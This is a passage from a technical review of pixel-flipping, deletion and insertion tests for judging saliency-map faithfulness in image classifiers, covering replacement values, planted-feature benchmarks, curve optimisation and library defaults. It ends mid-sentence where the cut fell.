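*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compares attention masking with three replacement values, using a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. The table gives deletion scores for some of the saliency methods, where lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout combines the attention shares from all layers with gradients for the chosen class, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM.

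| Ranking | Black | Darkest value in the scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ordering | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

The test barely separated any method from random ordering when it used black patches, but with attention masking the best methods beat random ordering by 0.176. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that masking is more reliable and that fixed replacement values probably fail because they create out-of-distribution images.

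But their black and white replacements were unusually extreme, at ten standard deviations below and above the mean, beyond any value in the test scans. With the darkest value in each scan, a more ordinary replacement, the best method led random ordering by 0.153, nearly as much as with masking. The two leading methods changed places between replacements, but their confidence intervals overlapped every time. The model was also right on only 57% of the 116 test samples, and one task with one network can't show how far the result generalises.

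### What dropping a patch measures

Dropping tokens handles the husky as Picard and colleagues would want, because it removes the snow and no replacement restores it. The result may not equal $v$, though, because a network trained on complete images wasn't trained to infer what a missing patch probably contained. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* offers a choice between the original network and a version fine-tuned with random masking. If the fine-tuning trains the masked network to reproduce the original's output for the complete photograph, the best it can do is return the average output over all photographs that match the visible patches, which is $v$. The fine-tuned network would then infer the missing snow from the snow that remains, and the husky's score would stay high. The original network is better for testing whether the classifier uses the snow, and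 the fine-tuned one for measuring lost information.

Dropping tokens can't test the fine structure of a pixel-level map, and it can cause an artefact even though nothing is replaced. *LibraGrad* (2024), which also drops patches, notes that a transformer may use some patches as a scratchpad for its own calculations, and criticises black patches because the network can still use them this way. But dropping a patch of empty sky that serves as a scratchpad may lower the score even though the sky contained no evidence about the class.

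## Do the curves measure faithfulness at all?

None of the repairs removes every artefact. How much the remaining ones matter depends on what researchers want from a pixel-flipping curve, which can be useful for one purpose and misleading for another. Some only want to know which of two saliency maps is better. Others want to know why a classifier recognised the dog in a particular photograph, or how the classifier behaves as a mathematical function.

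### Do answers to strange images count?

Defenders of the curves rely on controls. In the standard account, which Sarpong and Commey include in their taxonomy, a faithful map lowers the score faster than a random ordering does. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, want another control as well, the best possible order, which a researcher would have to find by brute-force search. Samek was one of the inventors of pixel-flipping. With both controls, one could place a map on a scale from random to best:

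$$\frac{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{map}} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{random}}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{best}} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{random}}}$$

In the earlier four-region example, the map scored 0.50 and random ordering scored 0.45. If the best of the 24 possible orders scored 0.60, the map would be a third of the way from the random score to the best score.

Arras and colleagues concede that altered images may lie outside the training data, which can cause artefacts and unreliable predictions. They also say the test may not suit its purpose, because it tracks how the prediction changes when someone alters the image, while a map should explain the classifier's current decision. The controls don't solve either problem. If a replacement does more damage in some positions than in others, the search for the best order will favour those positions.

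Hase, Xie and Bansal, who worked with text classifiers, raised a more basic objection in 2021. Training corrects a network's answers only on inputs that resemble the training data. Its answers to other inputs depend on accidents of training, such as its random starting weights. Two networks could agree on every ordinary input and disagree on altered ones, so a curve made from the altered ones can mislead people about the model's reasons.

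Brocki and Chung's results for two Food-101 networks are consistent with this objection, since the networks were almost equally accurate but produced different rankings of saliency maps. This is weak evidence, because the networks may also have used intact photographs differently. The objection is much weaker if the training data include altered inputs, as Hase and colleagues recommend.

Janzing and colleagues defended the use of unnatural inputs in a 2020 paper on Shapley values. A trained classifier is a function that returns an output for any grid of numbers, including grids that no camera would produce. If the aim is to explain this function, its outputs for unnatural images are legitimate evidence. Realistic replacements can give the wrong answer. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies only by snow in the left half of the image. If a test keeps a snowy right half and fills in the left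 realistically, the expected score $v$ stays high, because snow on the right makes snow on the left likely. The right half would get credit although it has no effect on the classifier's output.

The alternative is to fill the removed pixels $R$ from other photographs, without regard to the pixels that remain:

$$u = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_K, X_R)\big]$$

Most photographs have no snow on the left, so $u$ is low, as it should be, when the test keeps only the right half. One of the replacements that Blücher and colleagues tried estimates $u$ by pasting in parts of random training photographs. The resulting images can be strange, with a snowfield ending at a straight line where a kitchen begins.

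On this view, when a network classifies a photograph with black squares as a crossword puzzle, that is a fact about the network rather than an artefact. But then black, grey and pasted patches are all legitimate ways to test the same function, so no single curve can be the measure of a map's faithfulness. The network's response to a photograph with black squares also may not explain why it recognised the dog in the intact one.

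Hase and colleagues and Janzing and colleagues could therefore both be right, because they want to explain different things. We can test whether the curves at least rank maps correctly, but only with classifiers for which we already know which pixels matter.

### Planted evidence

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, created such classifiers by altering the training data. They randomly relabeled photographs of two easily confused bird species, so that the bird no longer helped predict the label. They then altered part of every photograph with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark, blurring the part or shifting its hue. Finally, they trained a ResNet-34 to predict the new labels.

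A network can do much better than 50% on this task only by using the alteration. With 200 test images, the chance of getting 95% right by guessing is below $10^{-43}$. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks, and 70 of them were more than 95% accurate. Those 70 must have relied almost entirely on the altered region, so a good map should put nearly all of its total score there.

None of the five saliency methods did so consistently. The best was SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. On average, it put 69% of its score in regions that covered 40% of the image, where a random map would have put 40% of its score there. For most combinations of method and alteration, the share didn't clearly rise during training, although the networks were relying on the alteration more and more.

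Zhou and colleagues scored the maps against the planted region, not with pixel-flipping, so their main results don't show whether a removal test would have ranked the methods the same way. But their design suggests a case where such a test would fail. A network can recognise a negative image by the *absence* of a watermark, so the correct map highlights the empty corner where the watermark would have been. If the test paints this corner grey, there is still no watermark, so the score should not fall and the correct map would get no credit. The expected score $v$, by contrast, would fall to about 0.5, since half of all images have a watermark in that corner.

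Zhou and colleagues object to removal tests for another reason. If a classifier responds whenever *either* of two features is present, removing one of them has no effect, so whichever the test removes first looks useless. Pixel-flipping partly escapes this objection because it keeps removing features. To see why this helps, we can add a third, irrelevant feature and compare two maps, one with both relevant features ranked at the top and another with one at the top and the other at the bottom.

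| | Scores as features disappear | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Both relevant features at the top, MoRF | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 |
| One at the top and one at the bottom, MoRF | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 |
| Both relevant features at the top, LeRF | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 |
| One at the top and one at the bottom, LeRF | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 |

MoRF correctly penalises the map that misses a feature, but LeRF doesn't, because one of the two features is enough to keep the score at 1.

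### A network built by hand

Planting a feature in the data doesn't guarantee that a network will use all of it. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images with informative objects both in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% training accuracy by using only the objects at the edge. Zhou and colleagues' design is less vulnerable to this problem, because random labels force the network to use the altered region. But a network might recognise a watermark by a few of its letters, and a faithful map would then highlight only those letters.

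Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by setting the weights by hand. Their main network identifies the most common colour among several coloured patches on a plain background. It has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters, but the logit for each colour is simply the number of pixels of that colour. Every pixel in a coloured patch therefore matters, and pixels of the same colour matter equally.

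Pixel-flipping works perfectly on the logit of this network if the replacement is the background colour. Replacing a pixel of the predicted colour lowers the logit by exactly 1, and replacing any other pixel leaves it unchanged. But Zhang and colleagues can switch on a second mode, in which any unfamiliar colour activates extra channels with random connections to the rest of the network. This imitates the unpredictable behaviour of trained networks on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose that, in this mode, the extra channels lower the logit by 3 when a pixel in one part of the background is blackened, and raise it by 2 when a pixel on a relevant patch is blackened. Blackening the relevant pixel then raises the logit by 1 overall, because losing the predicted colour still lowers it by 1. Pixel-flipping therefore scores a map that highlights that part of the background above one that highlights the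 relevant pixel.

Zhang and colleagues conclude from such simulations that the usual removal tests of faithfulness are unreliable. The simulations are direct evidence that a test's result can contradict a known answer, but the researchers built the unpredictable behaviour into the network. The simulations show what happens if a classifier reacts to unfamiliar pixels in this way, and measurements on real networks are needed to show how strongly real classifiers do so.

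### Questions about objects

Arras and colleagues built a benchmark, CLEVR-XAI, to test saliency maps against a known answer for a network trained in the ordinary way. It uses CLEVR, a collection of computer-rendered scenes with simple objects on a grey surface. The network receives a scene and a question, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. In the simpler half of the benchmark, each of the 39,761 questions is about one object, and the network answers 98.2% of them correctly. The map should highlight the object the question is about, out of the 3 to 10 in the scene.

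Arras and colleagues measured mass accuracy, their term for the share of a map's total score that lies on the target object. They also measured rank accuracy, which is the share of the map's top $K$ pixels that lie on the object, where $K$ is the number of pixels the object covers. Like pixel-flipping, rank accuracy depends only on how the map ranks the pixels. But they never alter an image, so out-of-distribution inputs can't affect either result.

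LRP did best, with a mass accuracy of 0.85 and a rank accuracy of 0.72. Integrated gradients got 0.71 and 0.53, and Grad-CAM only 0.09 and 0.17. These scores overstate the methods' accuracy, because Arras and colleagues tried several versions of most methods and reported the one that best matched the known answer. Integrated gradients scored only 0.27 on both measures when the reference image was black.

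The known answer also assumes that the network uses only the object's own pixels, though it could use the object's shadow or compare the object with its neighbours. Arras and colleagues checked this with questions about an object's colour, which is visible only on the object. The results barely changed, with LRP's mass accuracy rising from 0.85 to 0.87. This makes the assumption more credible, although the network might still use other parts of the image to identify the object in question.

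Guided backpropagation's success in a single-pixel removal test, which looked suspect earlier, wasn't necessarily a mistake. In CLEVR-XAI, the method matches integrated gradients on rank accuracy. It can't have done this simply by tracing every object, since it put 72% of its score on objects of any kind and 58% on the single target.

Like Zhou and colleagues, Arras and colleagues don't include pixel-flipping in their main experiments. Zhang and McMillan (2025) tested four of the same methods on an ImageNet ResNet-50 in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, so their scores allow a rough comparison. They used zero as the replacement value for both curves.

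| Method | Mass accuracy, CLEVR-XAI | Deletion, ImageNet (lower is better) | Insertion, ImageNet (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.065 | 0.154 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.117 | 0.395 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.125 | 0.257 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.139 | 0.563 |

Deletion ranks the four methods in the same order as CLEVR-XAI. Insertion almost reverses that order, with a rank correlation of −0.8. Zhang and McMillan's scores for VGG-16 give the same deletion and insertion orders.

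The comparison shows that the deletion and insertion curves can't both rank these four methods correctly, at least on ImageNet. It doesn't show that deletion is valid and insertion isn't. The networks and tasks differ, and two rankings of four methods would match by chance one time in 24. With a black reference image, integrated gradients would fall to third place in CLEVR-XAI, and the correlation with deletion would drop from 1 to 0.4. Grad-CAM's maps are also too coarse for small objects. For objects larger than 1,000 pixels, its rank accuracy rises from 0.17 to 0.55, level with the gradient.

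Zheng and colleagues ran a more direct check with noisy saliency maps, and plain removal recovered the known order in most cases but not all. Their experiment only compares a map with damaged copies of itself, which is easier than comparing different methods.

### One patch at a time

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024), obtain a partial answer key by measuring it. They train a network on images with one patch deleted, so that such images are no longer out-of-distribution. They then delete each patch of a test image in turn, record the drop in the network's output, and compare these drops with the map:

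$$\text{score} = \operatorname{rank\,corr}_i\big(a_i,\; f(x) - f(x^{(-i)})\big)$$

Here $a_i$ is the map's score for patch $i$, and $x^{(-i)}$ is the image without that patch. The correlation is 1 if the map ranks the patches in the same order as their measured drops. Hesse and colleagues also say that the deletions provably avoid leaking information about the class, which was a problem for ROAR.

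This removes the main reason to distrust the measured drops, but it requires testing a network trained for the purpose. Deleting patches one at a time also doesn't measure the effect of combinations. If either of two patches is enough for the prediction, deleting one changes nothing, so both appear irrelevant, and a map that correctly highlights them gets a poor score. Zhou and colleagues' objection therefore applies in full here, whereas the MoRF procedure would eventually remove both patches. To cover combinations, researchers have to delete several patches at once and train the network on those images too.

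### Searching for the best order

Another way to examine the test is to find the map with the best possible score, which should be an excellent explanation if the curve measures faithfulness.

Wang and Wang (2024), in *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations*, argue that earlier studies are circular because they use established saliency methods to judge the test that is supposed to judge those methods, so their conclusions depend on which methods they choose. In one of their examples, replacing pixels with blur instead of black completely changes the scores of the gradient and integrated gradients, but affects Grad-CAM's score much less.

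Their method, TRACE, searches directly among the possible deletion orders without using a saliency method. An image of 49 patches has $49!$ orders, about $6 \times 10^{62}$, and Wang and Wang prove that finding the best one is NP-hard. A simple shortcut is to delete whichever patch lowers the score most, then repeat. This takes only 1,225 runs of the classifier, and Wang and Wang report that it already beats all existing saliency methods by a wide margin.

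The shortcut can still miss the best order. Suppose the score is 1 if either of two features is present, plus 0.1 for a third. At first, only removing the third feature lowers the score, so the shortcut removes it first. The scores are then 1.1, 1.0, 1.0 and 0, averaging 0.775. Removing the two interchangeable features first gives 1.1, 1.1, 0.1 and 0, which lowers the average to 0.575. This is why Wang and Wang mainly use simulated annealing, which repeatedly swaps two patches and sometimes accepts a worse order to avoid getting stuck.

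They call the result the principled explanation for deletion, because it reflects how deleting features affects the prediction. Cai and colleagues disagree. They think the same work shows that people can optimise for the test and find feature orders that change the prediction as much as possible, which isn't the purpose of an explanation.

Both descriptions are accurate, and the disagreement is about whether deletion is what we want to explain. The best order is by definition the one that lowers the score most effectively with a given replacement, so if the replacement can lower the score by causing artefacts, the best order may produce them. For example, if black squares can make a network classify an image as a crossword puzzle, the fastest way to lower the score for "dog" may be to arrange the squares like a crossword. Arras and colleagues suggested the same search as a control and described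 its result as a valid explanation, so the scale from random to best has this problem too.

### Looking inside the network

Zhang and McMillan went further by optimising the insertion curve and then checking how the network produced its answers. Their method, EQO, finds five nested masks for each photograph, which replace 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of it. The optimiser adjusts each mask $\alpha$ to minimise

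$$-f_c\big(\alpha \odot x + (1-\alpha)\odot r\big) + \beta\,\Big|\sum_p \alpha_p - (1-q)N\Big|$$

The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel $p$, where 1 shows the photograph $x$ and 0 shows the reference $r$, a random solid colour. The first term rewards a high logit for the predicted class $c$. The second term keeps the visible area close to the required share. Here $q$ is the share replaced, $N$ is the number of pixels and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The saliency map is the average of the five masks.

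These maps achieved far higher insertion scores than existing methods on every network tested. On ImageNet, they scored 0.849 for ResNet-50, compared with 0.566 for the best existing method, and 0.729 for VGG-16, compared with 0.487. But the maps looked fragmented and noisy.

To find out whether the network was still using the same evidence, Zhang and McMillan looked at the channels in its last block of features. For each intact photograph, they switched off channels one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss hurt the prediction most, until the predicted class had lost more than half of its probability. They then recalculated the insertion score with these channels off:

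$$\rho = \frac{\text{insertion score with the channels off}}{\text{insertion score with the channels on}}$$

If a map's insertion score relies on the same channels as the original prediction, $\rho$ should be low. Switching off these channels leaves the intact photograph with less than half of its probability, by construction. On ResNet-50, existing saliency methods had $\rho$ between 0.38 and 0.46, so their insertion scores depended on these channels about as much as the photograph's prediction did. EQO had a $\rho$ of 0.82. Switching off the same number of random channels barely changed any method's score, with $\rho$ around 0.995.

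Zhang and McMillan call this pathway rerouting. The network gets the right answer for the partly covered photographs, but largely through features that it didn't need for the intact versions.

They also ran EQO on a completely black image to make the model predict a chosen class. On ResNet-50, this succeeded for 97.1% of the targets. A black image contains no evidence for any class, so the pattern drawn by the mask must have produced the prediction. This is the clearest demonstration that optimising the score can create evidence for a class instead of finding it in the image.

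Zhang and McMillan added a filter called ClipGrad to prevent rerouting. It blocks changes to the mask that would push the network's internal activations away from their values for the intact photograph. The strict version blocks all such changes, while the looser one only stops inactive neurons from becoming more active.

| Map, ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion minus deletion | $\rho$ | Chosen class from a black image |
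|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.125 | 0.355 | 0.382 | Not tested |
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.424 | 0.433 | Not tested |
| EQO, strict filter | 0.590 | 0.121 | 0.469 | 0.422 | 0.1% |
| EQO, looser filter | 0.626 | 0.093 | 0.533 | 0.458 | 0.1% |
| EQO, no filter | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.642 | 0.822 | 97.1% |

With the looser filter, EQO still beat every existing method on insertion, but it lost about four fifths of its lead on ResNet-50 and two thirds on VGG-16. Much of the original lead therefore seems to have come from rerouting, although the filter may also have blocked some legitimate improvements.

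Unfiltered EQO had the worst deletion score in the ResNet-50 comparison. In a linear model, the map with the best insertion score couldn't also have the worst deletion score. Combining the two curves doesn't expose the problem. Both use the same replacement, so their difference is the symmetric relevance gain, and unfiltered EQO has the highest value by a wide margin. A large gap between the LeRF and MoRF curves can therefore come from a map that someone has optimised for one of them.

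The internal test has weaknesses too. Switching off channels can put the network into an unnatural internal state, which is another form of the out-of-distribution problem. Zhang and McMillan acknowledge this and add that there is no threshold above which $\rho$ proves a map unfaithful. On a vision transformer, where they masked tokens instead of channels, unfiltered EQO had a ratio of 0.453, slightly below two established methods with 0.462 and 0.467. The test also missed a failure on VGG-16, where one variant of the filter had an ordinary $\rho$ of 0.424 but still produced the chosen class from a black image for 95.2% of the targets.

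### Control along one path

A curve for an image with 49 patches uses 50 versions of the image, out of $2^{49}$ (about $5.6 \times 10^{14}$) possible combinations of visible patches. A top score shows that the map's order controls the output along this one sequence of images. It is not direct evidence about the other combinations, or about how the network produces its outputs for the images in the sequence.

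Control along one path can still be evidence of faithfulness if an unfaithful map would be unlikely to achieve it. LRP and Grad-CAM don't search for a high score on each photograph, so when one of their maps clearly beats suitable control maps, one plausible explanation is that it ranks relevant pixels highly. The ordinary values of $\rho$ for existing methods support this. A high score for unfiltered EQO isn't evidence of this kind, because the optimiser would have found one whether or not the network used those pixels in the original photograph. Methods whose settings researchers tuned with the same test, such as MambaLIFT, fall somewhere in between.

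Ra-NEM, which Møller, Ibragimov and Igel published in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (October 2026), is another case in between. It optimises the area under the curves during training instead of separately for each photograph. The researchers write that, to their knowledge, nobody had optimised the curves directly before, but TRACE and EQO both had.

Ra-NEM uses a small network that reads the classifier's internal features and produces a map in a single pass. Its training relies on the fact that the area under an insertion curve is an average over the number of visible pixels:

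$$\text{area} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} f\big(x_{\text{top }k}\big)$$

Here $d$ is the number of pixels, and $x_{\text{top }k}$ shows only the $k$ pixels that the map ranks highest. For each training image, Møller and colleagues picked a few values of $k$ at random, replaced the pixels outside the top $k$ with zeros, blur or noise, and adjusted the small network to raise the probability of the original class. They trained it on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tested it on 1,000 others.

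They score maps by the insertion area with blur minus the deletion area with zeros. Ra-NEM averaged 0.494 over four classifiers, compared with 0.422 for RISE and 0.374 for integrated gradients. It came first on three of them but fifth on VGG-16, 0.139 behind RISE. Møller and colleagues suggest it did worse there because it has to predict the map for a new photograph and can't adjust it to the classifier's output. That might also make it less likely than EQO to find a trick for each image, but training on thousands of images could still teach it tricks that work on many of them.

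On ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, Ra-NEM led under every replacement they tried:

| Replacement, ConvNeXt | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.466 | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| Noise | 0.429 | 0.266 | 0.138 |
| Blur | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.160 |

However, Ra-NEM was trained on these same three kinds of replacement, so the table doesn't show how well it does with an unfamiliar one. In another test, which also used zeros, Møller and colleagues removed pixels until a ResNet-50 changed its prediction. They had to remove 17% of the image with Ra-NEM, 24% with RISE and 31% with integrated gradients.

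Randomising the classifier's weights also changed Ra-NEM's maps almost completely. This shows that the maps depend on what the classifier learned, but it doesn't rule out rerouting, because a trick that works on a particular network also depends on that network's weights. The main experiments include neither a planted answer nor a test like $\rho$. Ra-NEM's scores therefore show that it finds pixels that strongly control the output under familiar replacements, but they don't show whether the classifier used those pixels the same way when it saw the whole photograph.

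## Which other settings change the curve, and what should a report state?

After choosing a baseline, a researcher still has to decide which output to plot, how many pixels to replace at a time, where to stop and how to average the results. Each of these choices can change which saliency map scores best.

### Which output to follow

When a classifier is very confident, its softmax probability barely responds to lost evidence. Suppose there are two classes and the other class's logit stays at 0, so that a logit of $z$ for "dog" gives a probability of $1/(1+e^{-z})$. In this invented example, the test replaces four regions in the order of each of two maps:

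| Regions replaced | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A, logit | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4.4 |
| Map B, logit | 10 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 5.4 |
| Map A, probability | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Map B, probability | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Lower is better, so map A scores better on the logit and map B on the probability. Replacing map A's top region lowers the logit by 6 but the probability by only 0.02, because softmax is saturated, or almost flat, at logits that high.

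Either output can be the right choice, because the probability is closer to the classifier's decision and the logit is closer to the amount of evidence for the class. Logits have no common scale, so photographs with large logits count for more in an average. Dividing each drop by the photograph's starting score, one of the relative measures that DFKI lists, corrects this but gives a lot of weight to photographs whose score starts near zero.

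The test can track the score for either the predicted class or the true class, and the choice matters when the classifier is wrong. Suppose the classifier gives a scan of a benign lesion probabilities of 0.6 for malignant, 0.3 for benign and 0.1 for no lesion. Replacing the top patches of the map for "malignant" changes these to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The score for the predicted class falls by 0.4, as it should with a good map, but the score for the true class rises by 0.3. A test that tracks the true class would therefore rate the map poorly even though it correctly explains the classifier's mistake.

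### Steps, patches and signs

Replacing more pixels at each step makes the curve coarser. The earlier four-region example had MoRF scores of 0.90, 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, with an area of 0.375 under the curve. If the test replaces two regions at a time, it records only 0.90, 0.30 and 0.10, and the area for the same map becomes 0.40. With steps of 10% of the image, a map whose first 1% of pixels destroys the score can get the same result as a map that needs the full 10% to do so. But very small steps require many runs of the classifier, and Wickstrøm and colleagues note that removing only a few pixels at a time can have adversarial effects.

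A test that replaces patches also needs a rule for turning pixel scores into patch scores. Summing gives a patch with scores of +5 and −5 a total of zero, so it ranks below a patch with two scores of +1. If the patches are irregular segments, summing favours large segments, while averaging can favour small ones.

Using absolute instead of signed scores can change the ranking drastically. In the three-pixel example with a grey baseline, switching to absolute scores moved the matching map from the best possible score to nearly the worst, because the first pixel to be replaced counted against the class.

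The rule for breaking ties also affects the curve. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so a large part of its map can share the lowest score. Møller and colleagues assume a fixed rule for breaking ties. If that rule goes row by row from the top, a LeRF test starts by removing solid bands of the photograph. Breaking ties at random would scatter the removed pixels, which usually does more damage.

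### What an average can hide

Suppose one method has deletion scores of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.70 on three photographs, and another scores 0.20 on all of them. The second has the better average, 0.20 against 0.30, but the first did better on two of the three. A paired comparison, which takes the difference between the methods on each photograph, would show this.

Averages over several networks need the same care. Møller and colleagues compare Ra-NEM with three gradient-based methods on a ResNet-50. The scores they list for those three methods without a correction for noise are 0.343, 0.374 and 0.294, the same as the methods' averages over four networks. Ra-NEM's score is 0.607, above its four-network average of 0.494. They seem to have compared Ra-NEM's score on one network with the other methods' averages over four, which would exaggerate Ra-NEM's lead if the other methods' ResNet-50 scores are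 also above their averages.

### A worked case: breast scans

Poolpol and colleagues varied several settings on one network in a breast MRI study. They used 1,022 single-breast scans from the ODELIA Breast MRI Challenge 2025, with 792 for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing. Their classifier, a Medical Slice Transformer, treats each scan as a series of flat slices. A pretrained vision transformer, DINOv3, extracts features from each slice, and a second transformer combines them into a prediction.

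The researchers removed patches in steps of 5% of the scan and recorded the classifier's confidence. Besides the replacement, they varied the direction of the test (deletion or insertion), the part of the curve they scored, and whether the map explained one class or all three. These results all use attention masking, so differences in replacement don't affect the comparison. Grad-SAM weights the transformer's attention by the gradients for a class.

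| Map | Deletion, whole curve | Deletion, first 30% | Insertion, whole curve | Deletion, whole curve, map averaged over classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ordering | 0.512 | 0.173 | 0.505 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.117 | 0.637 | 0.475 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.336 | 0.110 | 0.621 | 0.409 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.142 | 0.525 | 0.403 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.133 | 0.583 | 0.421 |

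Areas over the first 30% are smaller because they cover less of the curve. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout tie on the whole deletion curve, but Rollout leads over the first 30% and Grad-CAM leads on insertion. HiResCAM is slightly behind Grad-SAM on the whole deletion curve but ahead on the other two measures. Grad-SAM clearly beats random ordering on deletion, but on insertion it leads by only 0.020 and the confidence intervals overlap.

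The largest change comes from averaging the maps over the three classes. Poolpol and colleagues did this to make a fair comparison with maps of the transformer's attention, which aren't specific to any class. A map of the last layer's attention scored 0.407 on deletion, much worse than ordinary Gradient Attention Rollout (0.336) but about the same as the averaged version (0.409). They conclude that class-specific methods owe part of their advantage to information about the class rather than to how they produce explanations.

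Grad-CAM fell the most, from joint first to last of the four. But for the averaged maps, Poolpol and colleagues also used absolute gradients instead of discarding negative values, which may explain some of the drop. Grad-CAM's advantage is also legitimate for someone who wants to know why the network chose "malignant", because that requires a class-specific map.

The small differences are hard to judge from the published confidence intervals. Poolpol and colleagues calculated an interval for each of the three classes and then averaged the bounds. If the classes are equally uncertain and their errors are independent, this makes the interval for the overall mean about 1.7 times too wide. The methods were also tested on the same scans, so two methods can differ reliably even if their intervals overlap. Paired differences between methods on each scan would have shown whether they do.

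Their paper lists the choice between predicted and true class among the decisions that affect such tests, but doesn't specify which class its own curves follow. The classifier was often wrong, so the choice could matter a good deal.

Besides attention masking, Poolpol and colleagues recommend comparing class-specific maps separately from other maps. They also want researchers to test saliency maps numerically before clinicians interpret them. They call for more standardised evaluations, which would leave researchers fewer settings to choose.

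### Settings chosen to favour a method

Wickstrøm and colleagues searched for settings that favoured a chosen method, varying both the number of pixels per step and the replacement. Their scores on the MNIST digits, where lower is better, show how much the step size can distort a comparison.

| Method | Original setting | Setting chosen for the gradient map | Ratio to original | Setting chosen for KernelSHAP | Ratio to original |
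|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 51.41 | 2.04 | 12.07 | 0.48 |
| Gradient | 20.23 | 41.57 | 2.05 | 9.72 | 0.48 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 49.25 | 2.06 | 11.53 | 0.48 |

In each chosen setting, all three scores changed by almost the same factor, probably because the area wasn't divided by the number of steps. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so replacing 28 at a time gives 28 altered images, with 27 intervals between them. Replacing 14 at a time gives 55 intervals, and replacing 56 gives 13. The resulting ratios, 55/27 = 2.04 and 13/27 = 0.48, match the table.

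The gradient map's lead over KernelSHAP therefore grew from 3.71 to 7.68 in one setting and shrank to 1.81 in the other, while the average height of the curves hardly changed. These changes counted as manipulations because the search criterion was a large difference between the raw scores.

The same arithmetic inflates another result. When Wickstrøm and colleagues searched for each method's best-scoring setting, LRP's score on MNIST improved from 25.20 to 7.86, a factor of 3.2. If the best setting used the fewest steps, which is likely, the number of intervals alone accounts for a factor of about 2.1.

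Choosing settings to favor one method sometimes changed which method won. On the chest X-rays of PneumoniaMNIST, LRP had the best (lowest) score in the original setting, with 21.31 against 22.06 for KernelSHAP and 23.28 for the gradient map. In the setting chosen for the gradient map, the gradient map won with 19.61 and LRP came last with 25.86. In the setting chosen for KernelSHAP, KernelSHAP won with 19.55, but the gradient map was close behind at 19.95. Such a small difference shouldn't decide which method is better, but readers wouldn't see how small it was if a paper reported only the winner.

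Their proposed defence is to average each method's rank over many settings, since doubling every score leaves the ranks unchanged. But the ranks varied a lot between settings. The overall average ranks of the top two methods, LRP and KernelSHAP, differed by only 0.02, with standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.31, so their order means little. Scoring every method in every setting also takes a lot of computation. Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest an open database of standardised results so that researchers can reuse each other's runs.

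### What the software does by default

If a paper doesn't list its settings, the defaults of a software library may have decided them. Quantus is a library for evaluating explanations, and Xplique is one for both making and evaluating them. Their standard removal tests start from different settings:

| Test | Replacement | Amount per step | Output followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantus, pixel-flipping | "Black" | 1 pixel | Probability |
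| Quantus, region perturbation | "Black" | One 8 × 8 patch, for 100 patches | Probability |
| Xplique's *Deletion* | 0 | A tenth of the image | Whatever the model returns |

The region test in Quantus implements the 2015 method of Samek and colleagues, but by default it fills 8 × 8 patches with black, whereas the original study filled 9 × 9 patches with uniform noise. A hundred of the smaller patches cover 12.8% of a 224 × 224 image, compared with 15.7% in the original study. The pixel-flipping test changes one pixel per step by default, which would require 50,176 altered versions of a 224 × 224 image, so most people who test photographs probably change that setting.

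Quantus calculates its black, white and mean values from the image array, so "black" isn't necessarily zero, and the same setting can produce different replacement values in different photographs. A third removal test, IROF, removes irregular segments and uses the mean by default in Quantus. In the *User guidelines*, Quantus' developers advise people to adjust the settings, including the baseline, to their task and data.

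Xplique's developers describe deletion as a test of the class probability, but the library doesn't add a softmax by default, so a model that returns logits will produce a logit curve. They warn that the choice of output, the number of steps and the share of the image removed "may drastically change the score". They suggest stopping earlier if the order of unimportant pixels doesn't matter, and advise against taking absolute values of signed maps. Xplique's insertion test starts from an all-zero image by default, whereas Petsiuk and colleagues started from a blurred one. With these defaults, the insertion curve is the LeRF curve read backward.

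Captum, a widely used library for PyTorch models, has no pixel-flipping curve in its *Metrics* module. One of the module's two measures, infidelity, tests whether a map predicts the size of the change in output after an image is altered, and the user has to write the function that alters the image. However, Captum's *Feature Ablation* method for making maps replaces features with zero by default. For a network with normalised inputs, zero is the mean colour.

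AttriBench runs its deletion test with every replacement and output function the user lists, which makes it easier to check several settings. Its default output is the logit, whereas Quantus uses the probability.

### What to report

A paper that uses pixel-flipping should state:

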